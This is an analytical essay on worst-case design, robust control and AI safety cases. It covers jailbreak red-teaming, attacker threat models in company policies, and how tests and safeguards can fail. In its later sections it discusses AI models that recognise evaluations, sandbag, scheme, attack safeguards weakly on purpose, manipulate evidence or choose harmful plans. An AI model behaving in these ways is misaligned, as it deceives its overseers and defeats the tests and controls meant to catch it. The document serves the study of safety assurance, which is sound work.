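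Ian Goodfellow was also a co-author of the 2018 critique, and he disagreed with part of it. He argued that designers should weigh accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy under attack according to the conditions they expect in use, including how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defence costs c percentage points on ordinary inputs and gains g points under attack. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes when attackers supply a share of inputs greater than

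c / (c + g).

Compared with the undefended model on the leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 model is 1.10 points less accurate on ordinary pictures (c) and 73.71 points more accurate under attack (g), so the defence raises overall accuracy if attacks make up more than about 1.5% of inputs. But Bunzel notes that the best undefended models get 99.5% of ordinary pictures right. Against one of those, c is 5.82, and the threshold rises to about 7% if that model also scores zero under attack. Both thresholds assume that attackers use only small pixel changes. If they use something else, g may be close to zero, and the defence could then reduce accuracy without any benefit.

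### No agreed distance for language

Researchers who study language models haven't agreed on even a simplified set of allowed attacks. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning and rewriting every word can preserve it. An attacker also doesn't have to stay close to an original text and can type anything.

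A successful attack is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a classifier. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) observes that researchers define robustness consistently for classifiers, because everyone reads the output as a category. A chatbot's answer can be partly harmful, or harmful but wrong. *Position* (2025), which claims in its subtitle that such research "is not making any progress", argues that the problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the small-change problem. That seems right about definitions, but defences may still have improved, since part of the paper's complaint is that progress has become hard to measure.

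Researchers specify whether the attacker can see the model's internals or only type into a chat window, how skilled the attacker is, and how much time and money the attacker has. Companies describe threat actors in a similar way in their safety policies. Testers can then recruit people who resemble the description to try to break the system, which is known as red-teaming. A bug bounty opens this testing to the public and pays anyone who finds a flaw.

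Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prominent example, describes separate classifiers that guard a language model against universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of harmful questions instead of just one. The paper's title gives the scale of the test as "thousands of hours" of red-teaming, which is a measure of human effort, whereas the image researchers would have reported ε.

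The test also needed a definition of a successful attack. Its grading criteria are whether an answer covers at least a set number of the topics in a rubric, has enough technical depth and offers concrete steps. Raising that number would make the same defence look stronger even though the answers stayed the same. In image research, the uncertain choice was mostly which inputs to permit, but here the evaluators also have to choose how much help to an attacker counts as a failure.

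*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that adds probes and arranges its classifiers in two stages. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, supported the red-teaming. The British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI also tested various versions. Outside testers are valuable because people who built a defence tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

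Hours of effort are hard to interpret. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If each hour counts as an independent test, the 3/n rule limits the rate of success to about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who together spend 100,000 hours could find about 100. They would need only one, because the finder could share it. The calculation also assumes that the attackers resemble the testers. A $10,000 prize attracts people who think $10,000 is worth the effort, so their failure provides little evidence about someone who expects to gain $1 million.

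A defence can also be less effective against a different kind of input. In 2025 Zaremba and colleagues proposed protecting models from attacks by letting them reason longer before answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) points out that this works less well when the attack is in a picture, even if the attacker can't see the model's internals. With the most reasoning tested, attacks on o1-v, a model that accepts images, still succeeded 39% of the time. The paper suggests that a model can't reliably follow its security instructions on inputs it represents badly, however long it reasons.

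### An attacker can read the set

An attacker can read the paper that describes a defence, see which attacks it covers and choose another. Physical hazards don't adapt in this way. Wind doesn't get stronger because a building was designed for a certain load, and a camera's delay doesn't grow because an engineer has proved the loop stable up to 0.15 seconds.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks anyone who tests a published defence to stay within the threat model its designers stated. It says that an attack outside that model may be important research but "is not a break of the defense". This rule is fair to the designers, who never claimed to stop such an attack, and it keeps results comparable. It follows the same convention as robust optimization, where a decision maker is responsible only for data inside the uncertainty set. However, the rule does not protect a system's owner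 from attacks outside the threat model.

Because attackers adapt to defences, the probability of an attack outside the set a defence covers depends on the set itself, whereas publishing a roof's design load doesn't change the probability of heavier snow. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed each month, half by small pixel changes and half by other means, and a new defence is proven to stop every small pixel change. Successes would fall to 500 if attackers didn't respond, but only to 900 if 400 of the 500 blocked attackers switched to another method that works. The proof is valid in both cases, but a forecast based on past attack records would have been 500.

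A defence against people helps mostly by making the remaining attacks harder. Gilmer and colleagues describe malware detectors that companies use even though they know a determined attacker can evade them. These detectors can still be worthwhile if they catch unsophisticated attackers or look for features that are hard to change. A defence certified against only a small set of attacks might be worthwhile for the same reason, but only if someone has checked how much effort the next-easiest attack takes, which for a stop sign means putting a bag over it.

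It also matters who moves first. Most research on small changes requires a defender to commit to one model and then face every attack that anyone can devise for it. Gilmer and colleagues note that defenders have a significant advantage if the attacker has to go first, because they can collect examples of the attack and train against them. In spam filtering, the two sides take many turns. Gilmer and colleagues praise one filter designed to catch the deliberate misspellings that spammers were already using, although it could never have stopped every possible spam message and nobody had a perfect filter even years later.

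## Can designing for the worst case make a system less safe?

Designing for the worst case can make a system less safe if protecting it against one rare combination of conditions weakens its protection against a more common condition. The worst-case calculation misses this loss if the common condition lies outside the uncertainty set. More often, an uncertainty set that is too large wastes money or performance and leaves the system about as safe as before.

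### Two controllers for one machine

The clearest example comes from Chen and colleagues, in the same paper that compares modelled conditions with possible ones. They study about the simplest system that can run away. If x is the error, meaning the distance from the desired state, then

rate of change of x = p × x − q × (the controller's correction).

Control engineers write this plant as q/(s − p). An uncorrected error grows if p is positive and dies away if p is negative, while q measures how strongly the system responds to a correction. Nobody knows either number exactly. Chen and colleagues assume that they vary independently and follow bell curves, p with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10, and q with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5.

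Controller B always applies a correction of twice the error, so the error dies away as long as p is below 2q. Controller A smooths its correction over about a tenth of a second. Against a steady error it builds up to a correction of three times the error, which makes it stronger than B but slower. It needs p to be below 3q and also below 10, because above 10 the error grows too fast for the smoothed correction, however strongly the system responds. (One line of the paper misprints B's condition, but the appendix has it right.)

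The uncertainty set is a square of radius r, so p and q can each differ from their means by up to r. Both controllers do worst at the corner where p is highest and q is lowest. B reaches its limit there when −10 + r = 2(20 − r), which gives r = 16.67. A reaches its limit when −10 + r = 3(20 − r), which gives r = 17.5.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 30/(s + 10) | 2 |
| Fails if | p exceeds 10 or 3q | p exceeds 2q |
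| Guaranteed radius | 17.5 | 16.67 |
| Probability of failure | 2.3%, or 1 in 44 | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,900 |

The last row is simple to calculate. A fails mostly when p exceeds 10, which is two standard deviations above its mean. B fails when 2q − p drops below zero. That quantity has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so zero is 3.54 standard deviations below the mean. A, which has the larger guaranteed set, is therefore 112 times as likely to fail as B.

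Suppose a customer asks for a guarantee up to radius 16.5. Both controllers qualify, and the engineer can choose B. If the customer then raises the radius by 3%, to 17, for extra safety, only A qualifies, and A is 112 times as likely to fail as B.

### Where the failures are

The square of radius 17 covers 91% of cases. A never fails inside it but fails in about a quarter of the cases outside. B fails in one corner of the square, where p is near 7 and q is near 3. This corner makes up 0.02% of the square's area and has a probability below one in a million. Outside the square, B fails in only 0.23% of cases.

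A works where B fails in only roughly 2 cases in 100,000, when q is between 0 and 5 and p is between 2q and 3q but no more than 10, while B works where A fails in about 2,260. Comparing guaranteed radii would still lead to choosing A, because the corner of the square falls in the region that favours A.

The square also treats one unit of p as equivalent to one unit of q, although p varies twice as much. If the engineer measures each side of the set in standard deviations, A's guarantee extends to 2 standard deviations and B's to 2.5, which is the right ranking. So the main fault in this example is the shape of the set, not the demand for a guarantee. But the engineer has to know how much p and q vary to correct the shape, and a worst-case method is supposed to work without that knowledge.

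A larger set wouldn't remove the problem of what lies outside it, because Chen and colleagues proved that every such controller fails at some parameter value beyond the assumed range. Their proof uses a polynomial that describes the closed loop. The loop can be stable only if all the polynomial's coefficients are positive. Each uncertain parameter enters one of the coefficients linearly, so moving that parameter far enough in one direction makes the coefficient negative. For A the coefficients are 10 − p and 30q − 10p, and for B the only one is 2q − p.

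The theorem applies equally to A and B, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The engineer still has to find out how likely the failing values are.

### How much does the example prove?

Chen and colleagues replace an unverified set with a probability distribution that is also unverified. Nearly all of A's risk comes from the tail of the bell curve above p = 10, and few engineers have enough data to be sure of a distribution's tail. If inspectors rejected every machine with p above 10, A would fail in about 2 cases in 100,000 and B in about 4, so A would be the safer controller.

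The ranking does survive a wide range of bell curves. By a condition that Chen and colleagues derive, B is safer whenever q's standard deviation is less than about 1.15 times p's, and in the example it is half. In a companion paper, Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, concede that designers generally don't know the coverage of their sets. They fall back on a weaker assumption, that small deviations are likelier than large ones and no direction is special. They then ask on what share of ever larger sets a controller works. For the two controllers here, the shares on which each one fails are:

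| Radius of the square | A fails on | B fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 24% | 11% |

A does better than B up to a radius of about 20, but never by much more than half a percentage point. Beyond that, B does much better. B is therefore the better choice unless the engineer has good reason to think that deviations above 20 almost never happen. The guaranteed radius marks where failures begin but doesn't measure how quickly they increase after that.

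A more damaging objection is that Chen and colleagues picked the controllers to make the point. They require B's constant gain to be lower than 3. A constant gain of exactly 3 has the same guaranteed radius as A, 17.5, and fails only about once in 19,000 cases. An engineer who compared A with that controller would have found no conflict between the guarantee and the risk, though in a real loop, delay might rule out the higher gain. The paper's second example is more extreme, with a set that covers 99% of cases and a ratio of about 22,000, but it uses the same two types of controller. Two constructed examples can't establish that such reversals are "not uncommon", as Chen and colleagues claim, but they do show that the size of a guarantee can be a very bad guide to which of two designs is safer.

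### Robust to one error, fragile to another

There are reasons to expect the same pattern elsewhere. John Doyle, whose LQG counterexample showed how fragile an optimal controller can be, and Jean Carlson describe a general mechanism in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. Optimising a system to perform well despite known hazards pushes it towards rare, specialised arrangements that cope well with those hazards but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected changes. The standard example is a forest whose planner places firebreaks according to where sparks usually land. If sparks start landing in other places, the layout may do badly.

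This planner relies on assumed probabilities, so the weakness isn't peculiar to worst-case design and can also affect Chen and colleagues' probabilistic alternative. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, reply that the planner can aim to avoid total ruin rather than maximise yield. The resulting risk-averse layout is more robust than the fully optimised one, even when the optimisation contains no mistakes.

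A robust design can be more fragile than one that ignores uncertainty. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) shows that each uncertainty set protects against a particular kind of error, and that reducing sensitivity to one kind can increase sensitivity to another.

For instance, suppose two designs each have three equally likely outcomes. The first has losses of 0, 10 or 20, and the second has losses of 5, 5 or 21, so the first has a slightly lower average loss. A cautious designer allows for each outcome's probability to be up to a quarter higher than estimated. The worst average loss is then 12.5 for the first design and 11.7 for the second, so the designer picks the second. Now suppose the real error is different, and something forces the worst outcome a quarter of the time. The first design then averages 12.5 and the second 13, so the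 designer would have done better to trust the original estimates and pick the first.

The cautious designer went wrong because the chosen set mostly penalises designs whose best outcome is very good, since that outcome can become less likely. Gotoh and colleagues recommend finding out which errors would hurt the simple design most, then choosing the set to match those errors.

### The price of a large set

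The loss from designing for the worst case is usually in performance. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) gives the example of a company that places a hub to minimise the average squared distance to its customers. If the uncertainty set lets the customers be anywhere in a region, the hub goes in the middle of the region, wherever they really live. Suppose 99 customers live at one end of a 100 km road and one lives at the other end. The best site for these customers is 1 km from the 99, with an average squared distance of 99 km². Designing for the worst case puts the hub at 50 km, where the average is 2,500 km². This gives a better guarantee, that no customer is ever more than 50 km away, but 99 of the 100 customers are worse off.

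Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a popular way to make such designs less conservative in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Since uncertain quantities rarely all take their worst values together, the designer chooses a "budget of uncertainty", Γ (gamma), and requires the design to work if any Γ of the quantities take their worst values while the others stay at their nominal values. The budget can range from zero, where the design only has to work at the nominal values, to the total number of quantities, where it has to work for every combination of their extreme values.

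In one of their examples, a program chooses from 200 items to fill a container with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight could be off by up to 10%. Guarding against all 200 errors at once reduces the value by 5.5%. Guarding against about 37 reduces it by only 1.54%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57%.

That is a very good trade-off, but it depends on the errors being independent and equally likely to go in either direction. If a faulty scale made every item 10% heavier than its label, the container would be overweight, and the 0.57% would not have accounted for that. The budget excludes the case where everything goes wrong together, so it suits quantities whose errors have no common cause.

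The added cost also varies from problem to problem. In an example from *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025), cutting the probability of failure from about 9% to 0.9% roughly quadrupled the design's cost. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) mentions power grids, where an oversized uncertainty set can lead planners to build unneeded infrastructure that consumers have to pay for.

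A recent result from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, measures the same loss. *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates an object whose position and speed must each stay between −2 and 2. A strict worst-case controller keeps the object where no permitted disturbance could push it over a limit. That region covers 23.6% of the permitted one and excludes 41.7% of the high-reward areas. The Fuz-RL method instead weights small and large disturbances differently. It earned 2.17 times as much reward and stayed safe 97% of the time, while methods that ignored disturbances risked crossing a limit 32.6% of the time.

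The strict controller was not less safe here. Wan and colleagues describe its safety as absolute, so Fuz-RL's extra reward came with a 3% rate of violations. That rate would be acceptable for a warehouse robot that sometimes has to stop and restart, but not for an airliner. Wan and colleagues also placed two of the four reward peaks just outside the permitted limits, which makes caution appear to sacrifice more reward than it would if the peaks lay near the middle.

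### When does a larger set help?

Enlarging the set of conditions a design must handle affects safety only if it changes the design. If the current design already handles the added conditions, the guarantee improves but the risk stays the same. For example, raising the required radius from 17 to 17.5 does not change a machine that already uses controller A. If the added conditions never occur, the larger set may change the design without preventing any failures.

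Designing for a larger set of conditions makes a system safer if the added conditions can occur, the old design would have failed in some of them, and the new design still tolerates the other conditions that the old one did. Replacing the constant gain of 2 with a gain of 3 comes close to meeting all three requirements, and it cuts the risk to about a quarter of what it was. If a change gives up none of the old design's tolerance, the engineer can tell without probabilities that it can't increase the risk, though probabilities may still help to decide whether the change is worth the money.

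Designing for the worst case makes a system less safe only if the design loses tolerance for some conditions as it gains tolerance for others. If all failures are equally bad, designing for the larger set increases the risk whenever the conditions lost are more likely than those gained. Such trades are common when a design must divide a fixed amount of something. Under Bode's integral, making a control system less sensitive to disturbances at some frequencies makes it more sensitive at others. Similarly, strengthening one part of an aircraft leaves less of the weight allowance for the rest. An expensive guarantee may also lead people to choose a cheaper system that has none.

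Designers can reduce the danger by setting requirements outside the set too. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) describes a method that allows a requirement to be violated when conditions fall outside the set, but limits how fast the violation grows as conditions move further away. Kurtz and van Parys consider every size of set instead of choosing one. For each size, they compare a design's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that any design could achieve, and they keep the gap small across all sizes. Their tests, which measured cost rather than safety, used a problem much like filling the container. The resulting designs balanced average and worst-case cost on new data better than designs from earlier methods did.

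An engineer choosing between two designs can also look only at the conditions in which one fails and the other works, which requires much less knowledge than specifying a full probability distribution. For A and B, it is enough to know that cases where p rises above 10 and B still works are more common than cases where q falls below 5. Ordinary test records might settle this even if they were far too short to establish either controller's probability of failure.

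## What worst cases do AI safety cases assume?

Most AI safety cases assume a worst attacker, described by skill, money and access, and a worst model, described by what it can do and whether it might deceive the people testing it. AI companies describe the attackers in some detail, but they have much weaker evidence for what they assume about the model, partly because a capable model may be able to tell when someone is testing it.

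### The parts of a safety case

Two papers from 2024 gave AI safety cases their present form. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case for a "frontier" system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, into four parts. The objective is the main claim, the argument breaks it into smaller claims, the evidence supports those smaller claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. A reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the case shows otherwise.

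Their example is a language model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. Nobody could test that directly, because by the 3/n rule it would take 30 million years of use without such an event.

The argument therefore relies on a substitute, in which experts list dangerous abilities and tests show that the model doesn't have them. This supports the objective only if every likely route to 1,000 deaths requires an ability on the list, so the list serves as an uncertainty set. Buhl and colleagues accept that a company has to justify its list as well as show that it tested the model against it.

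The scope can hide other large assumptions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that it include entries such as how long the case remains valid, which uses it excludes, and assumptions like a safeguard's resistance to jailbreaks. A case can state in one line that a filter resists jailbreaks, but if that's false, the rest of the case may be worthless. The scope also tends to be very broad for a general-purpose model, because people use it for so many purposes. Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead.

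Safety engineers have criticised this approach for starting too late. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects that AI developers mostly test a finished model and call it safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engine makers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but their case for safety rests mainly on decisions they made throughout the design process. This matters for the worst case because a test covers only the conditions somebody thought to try, while a design decision can sometimes remove a hazard altogether.

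The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who also recommend building the case during development and updating it after release. AI developers would also find it harder to follow the engine makers' example. An engineer can usually explain how a thicker blade helps an engine survive a bird strike, but nobody can trace most of a model's behaviour to particular training decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* itself concedes that developers can't completely remove knowledge relevant to weapons from training data, because there is too much data.

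### Where the system ends

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how an engineer usually decides what a safety case is about before listing hazards. The engineer draws a system boundary around the parts the designer is responsible for and treats everything else as the environment. A boundary that is too tight leaves out risks the designer should have dealt with, while one that is too wide makes the designer answer for things nobody involved can control. The engineer then states the operational design domain, which is the set of environmental conditions in which the system should be safe.

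For an AI agent that writes software inside a company, the boundary could enclose only the model, or it could also include the program that lets the model run commands, the passwords it can reach, the software that monitors it and the staff who approve its work. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests dividing such an arrangement into subsystems, for example an agent together with the classifier that checks its outputs. Developers first argue that no subsystem is likely to cause a disaster alone, then consider how subsystems could cause one together. This is sensible, but the work grows quickly, since a company with 100 subsystems has 4,950 pairs to consider, as well as larger groups.

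*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied three methods from systems safety to the same example, an AI coding agent inside a leading AI company. It identified hazardous scenarios that current company frameworks don't address, and recorded where each analysis had to stop because the company's operational data wasn't public. Outsiders can therefore find gaps in a company's uncertainty set, but they often can't tell how likely those gaps are to matter. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) also argue for assessing the whole system.

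A safety case written for the day of release can also leave out earlier dangers. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a thief could steal a company's algorithms and use them to cause harm even if the company never released a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates the stages. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them during internal use, and after release must also protect against misuse by the public.

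Authors also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Safety Cases* covers catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic refers to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" but gives no number. An accident that kills 60 people would therefore count as a failure only under OpenAI's definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage passes a threshold like these, and who decides.

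### Anthropic's list of attackers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains one of the clearest lists of chosen worst cases. It sets four thresholds and recommends what any developer should be able to argue if its models pass them.

| Threshold | Who or what might cause the harm | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to make known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
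| AI replaces the rare experts needed for new chemical or biological weapons | Teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The same for these teams, to a higher standard |
| People rely heavily on AI in high-stakes settings | The AI itself | It won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates or greatly speeds up top-level research | Top-tier states, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself | No user or insider gains significant help towards a catastrophe, and the AI is unlikely to cause one |

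For the two weapons thresholds, the relevant attackers lack expertise the model could supply. One is a person with a science degree but no practical expertise. The other is a well-funded team that can hire ordinary experts but, without the model, would need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design a new weapon. Defining attackers by what they lack is better than defining them by money alone, because a rich team that already employs such a specialist might gain little from the model.

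The policy leaves a lot to judgement. In a footnote, Anthropic says it focuses on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors", which is a claim about probability but gives no figure. The security needed to stop theft also depends on politics. Anthropic recommends defending against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, and would not require companies under such a regime to treat one another as threats. This makes some sense, because a thief who has to follow the same safety rules is less dangerous. But it means that a treaty could shrink the uncertainty set even if no company improved its security.

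The conditions in the table are also recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It expects to meet the first and third continuously but offers no guarantee, because attackers adapt and AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

An author can easily redraw such a set, as Anthropic did with company insiders. The older version of its policy had a security standard called ASL-3, which excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The current policy still relies on ASL-3 protections for its weapons thresholds, and mentions insiders only at the threshold for automated research. The exclusion may honestly describe what the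 company's security could withstand, but the amendment did not make a skilled employee with a grudge any less dangerous.

### Comparing the companies

OpenAI ranks attackers in much the same way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, sorts models into tiers by what they could help someone do. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background who want to make a known weapon. It reaches the top tier if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it could carry out the whole process on laboratory equipment without a person. For cyberattacks, the middle tier covers help to small organisations, and the top tier covers attacks that need little or no human guidance.

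Both companies measure that help against a fixed point in the past. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools available in 2021. If each of five successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 20%, none would look alarming compared with its predecessor, but together they would raise the chance to about two and a half times its original level. A fixed baseline reveals this cumulative increase, but it can exaggerate how much good a company would do by withholding one model when attackers can already use a rival's.

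Unlike Anthropic's thresholds, OpenAI's tiers don't rank states or insiders, and OpenAI's framework deals with theft in a separate section on security. Google DeepMind's framework has "Critical Capability Levels", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares to the safety integrity levels that engineers use for industrial equipment. Safety integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, whereas AI companies set their own levels under voluntary commitments.

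These documents change quickly. OpenAI (2026) describes its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks, and the governance framework as a public account of the relevant parts. By August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

### What to assume about the model

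A structural engineer can describe the worst case for a bridge entirely in terms of loads and materials, because a bridge has no plans of its own. An AI developer also has to assume something about what the model would do if it had the chance. *Safety Cases* distinguishes four kinds of argument. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to maintain its payment software. The developer could argue that the agent can't steal money (inability), that it could but reliably won't (trustworthiness), or that safeguards would stop it if it tried (control). The developer could also rely on another AI system that has judged the agent safe (deference), but would then need one of the other arguments for that second system.

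Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, the easiest argument to support. If a model can't write a working attack, its motives hardly matter. But this argument stops working as models become more capable. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did have them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A safety case for Astra's hacking abilities therefore can't rely on inability.

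Anthropic faced a milder version of this problem. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research that applied at the time. But in the system cards for that model and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, it warned that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming hard and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic responded with a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, instead of relying only on its finding that the model had not crossed the threshold.

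Tests of ability are also one-sided, because completing a task shows that a model has the ability, while failing may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts, for example, will succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated some models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. This cautious rule rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold.

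*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate (2025)* shows what an argument from trustworthiness might look like. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and developers hope that training them this way rewards honesty. The sketch makes four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest once in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. It also lists research problems that researchers would have to solve before the argument was compelling.

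The claim about tolerable errors depends heavily on which errors the system makes. Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 answers are dishonest. Ordinary checking may be enough if those 10 are scattered at random over routine questions, but they could be a disaster if they all concern the security of the company's own computers. The average rate of honesty is the same in both cases, so the argument also has to show that the system doesn't choose when to be dishonest.

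The most conservative assumption is that the model may deceive. The developer then doesn't need to know the model's motives, but does need a good estimate of its abilities, because safeguards have to stop the strongest attempt it could make. Safeguards also use computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

The Anthropic policy combines these approaches. Its threshold for AI in high-stakes settings depends on what a system could do if it were directed towards sabotage, whether or not anyone has directed it that way. Once a system passes that threshold, the developer can at first base its safety case mainly on the system's limited abilities. As those abilities grow, Anthropic expects the case to include restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive.

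### When a model recognises a test

All of these arguments use tests, and a test is less informative if the model can recognise it. The companies already plan for this. One example OpenAI gives of its lowest tier for loss of control is a model that can understand that it is being evaluated if prompted, and may subtly underperform when told to. A middle-tier model could reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. The middle-tier definition is awkward to apply because the better a model is at evading detection, the less likely evaluations are to reveal that it meets the definition.

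How strongly a clean test record counts as evidence against deception depends on how often a deceptive model fails to recognise a test. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in every test it recognises and misbehaves in half of those it doesn't. If it isn't deceptive, it always behaves well. The model then passes 10,000 independent tests.

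| Share of tests that a deceptive model would miss | Chance that a deceptive model passes all 10,000 | Tester's new estimate that the model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 9.6% |
| None | 100% | 10% |

The record is the same in every row, but it is excellent evidence in the first row and almost worthless in the second. Testers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but this may miss cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. Making tests more realistic is therefore likely to help more than running more of them, at least once the model recognises nearly all existing tests.

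This most weakens arguments from trustworthiness, whose main evidence is good behaviour under test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites work by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If the training also made the model better at recognising tests, some of that reduction might disappear in real use, and we can't tell how much from the two percentages alone.

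A model's ability to recognise tests weakens an inability argument less, because the model would also have to underperform on purpose. Testers can make that harder by training the model on the task, which draws out more of its ability. Still, a developer who infers inability from a failed task is assuming that the model tried, which is an assumption about its disposition.

If the developer assumes that the model may deceive, the safety case can't rely on the model's good behaviour in tests. Testers can instead order the model to attack the safeguards and check whether the safeguards hold. But a deceptive model could deliberately attack weakly, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer therefore also needs evidence that the testers have brought out the model's full ability, so even the most pessimistic assumption doesn't remove the problem of deception in tests.

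At its highest threshold, Anthropic questions the rest of the evidence as well as the tests. AI systems might by then do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so Anthropic recommends that analysts carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence. In an ordinary safety case, such as one for an aircraft, engineers can assume that the system being assessed didn't help produce the assessment.

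### Proving the plan instead of trusting the planner

Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, in which a verifier proves that an AI meets a specification within a world model. Safety would then depend less on the AI's character. Suppose an AI plans the chlorine supply for a town's drinking water, and the specification caps the concentration at 4 milligrams per litre. The AI plans to add chlorine at a steady rate that produces 2 milligrams per litre at normal water flow. In the world model, the flow stays within 20% of normal, so the concentration can't rise above 2.5 milligrams per litre, and the verifier can easily prove that the plan meets the specification. The proof is about the plan, so it doesn't depend on whether the AI meant well.

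The usual objection is that the world model is itself an unverified uncertainty set. If a burst pipe cuts the flow to 40% of normal, the concentration rises to 5 milligrams, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. This reply is stronger than it first looks, because people can act on a stated assumption. The waterworks can measure the flow and stop the pump whenever it leaves the 20% range, much as Smith and Doyle would check a model continuously against new data. But this works only for conditions that somebody thought to include and can measure. A flow meter won't show, for example, that the staff have begun to approve the AI's plans without reading them.

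The problem is more serious if the AI that proposes the plans is deceptive. Suppose a million plans pass the verifier, and 1,000 of them would cause harm through something the world model leaves out. A planner that picks at random will choose a harmful plan once in 1,000 times on average, but one that looks for harmful plans could choose one every time, each with a valid proof. The proof still rules out every harmful plan that the world model can describe, which may be most of them. But the risk from the rest depends on the planner's motives, which the proof was supposed to make irrelevant. It also depends on the motives of any AI that helps write the world model.

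### Do the methods of safety engineering fit an agent?

Long, a doctoral student who works among the University of York's safety engineers, argues that it isn't clear how to apply their methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work at all. Trying to apply them immediately raises hard scientific problems, which he identifies with those of agent foundations, the field that studies in theory what an agent is and how it reasons and pursues goals. He argues that the engineering methods already presuppose answers to some of these problems, so engineers can't make AI safe first and leave scientists to settle the theory later.

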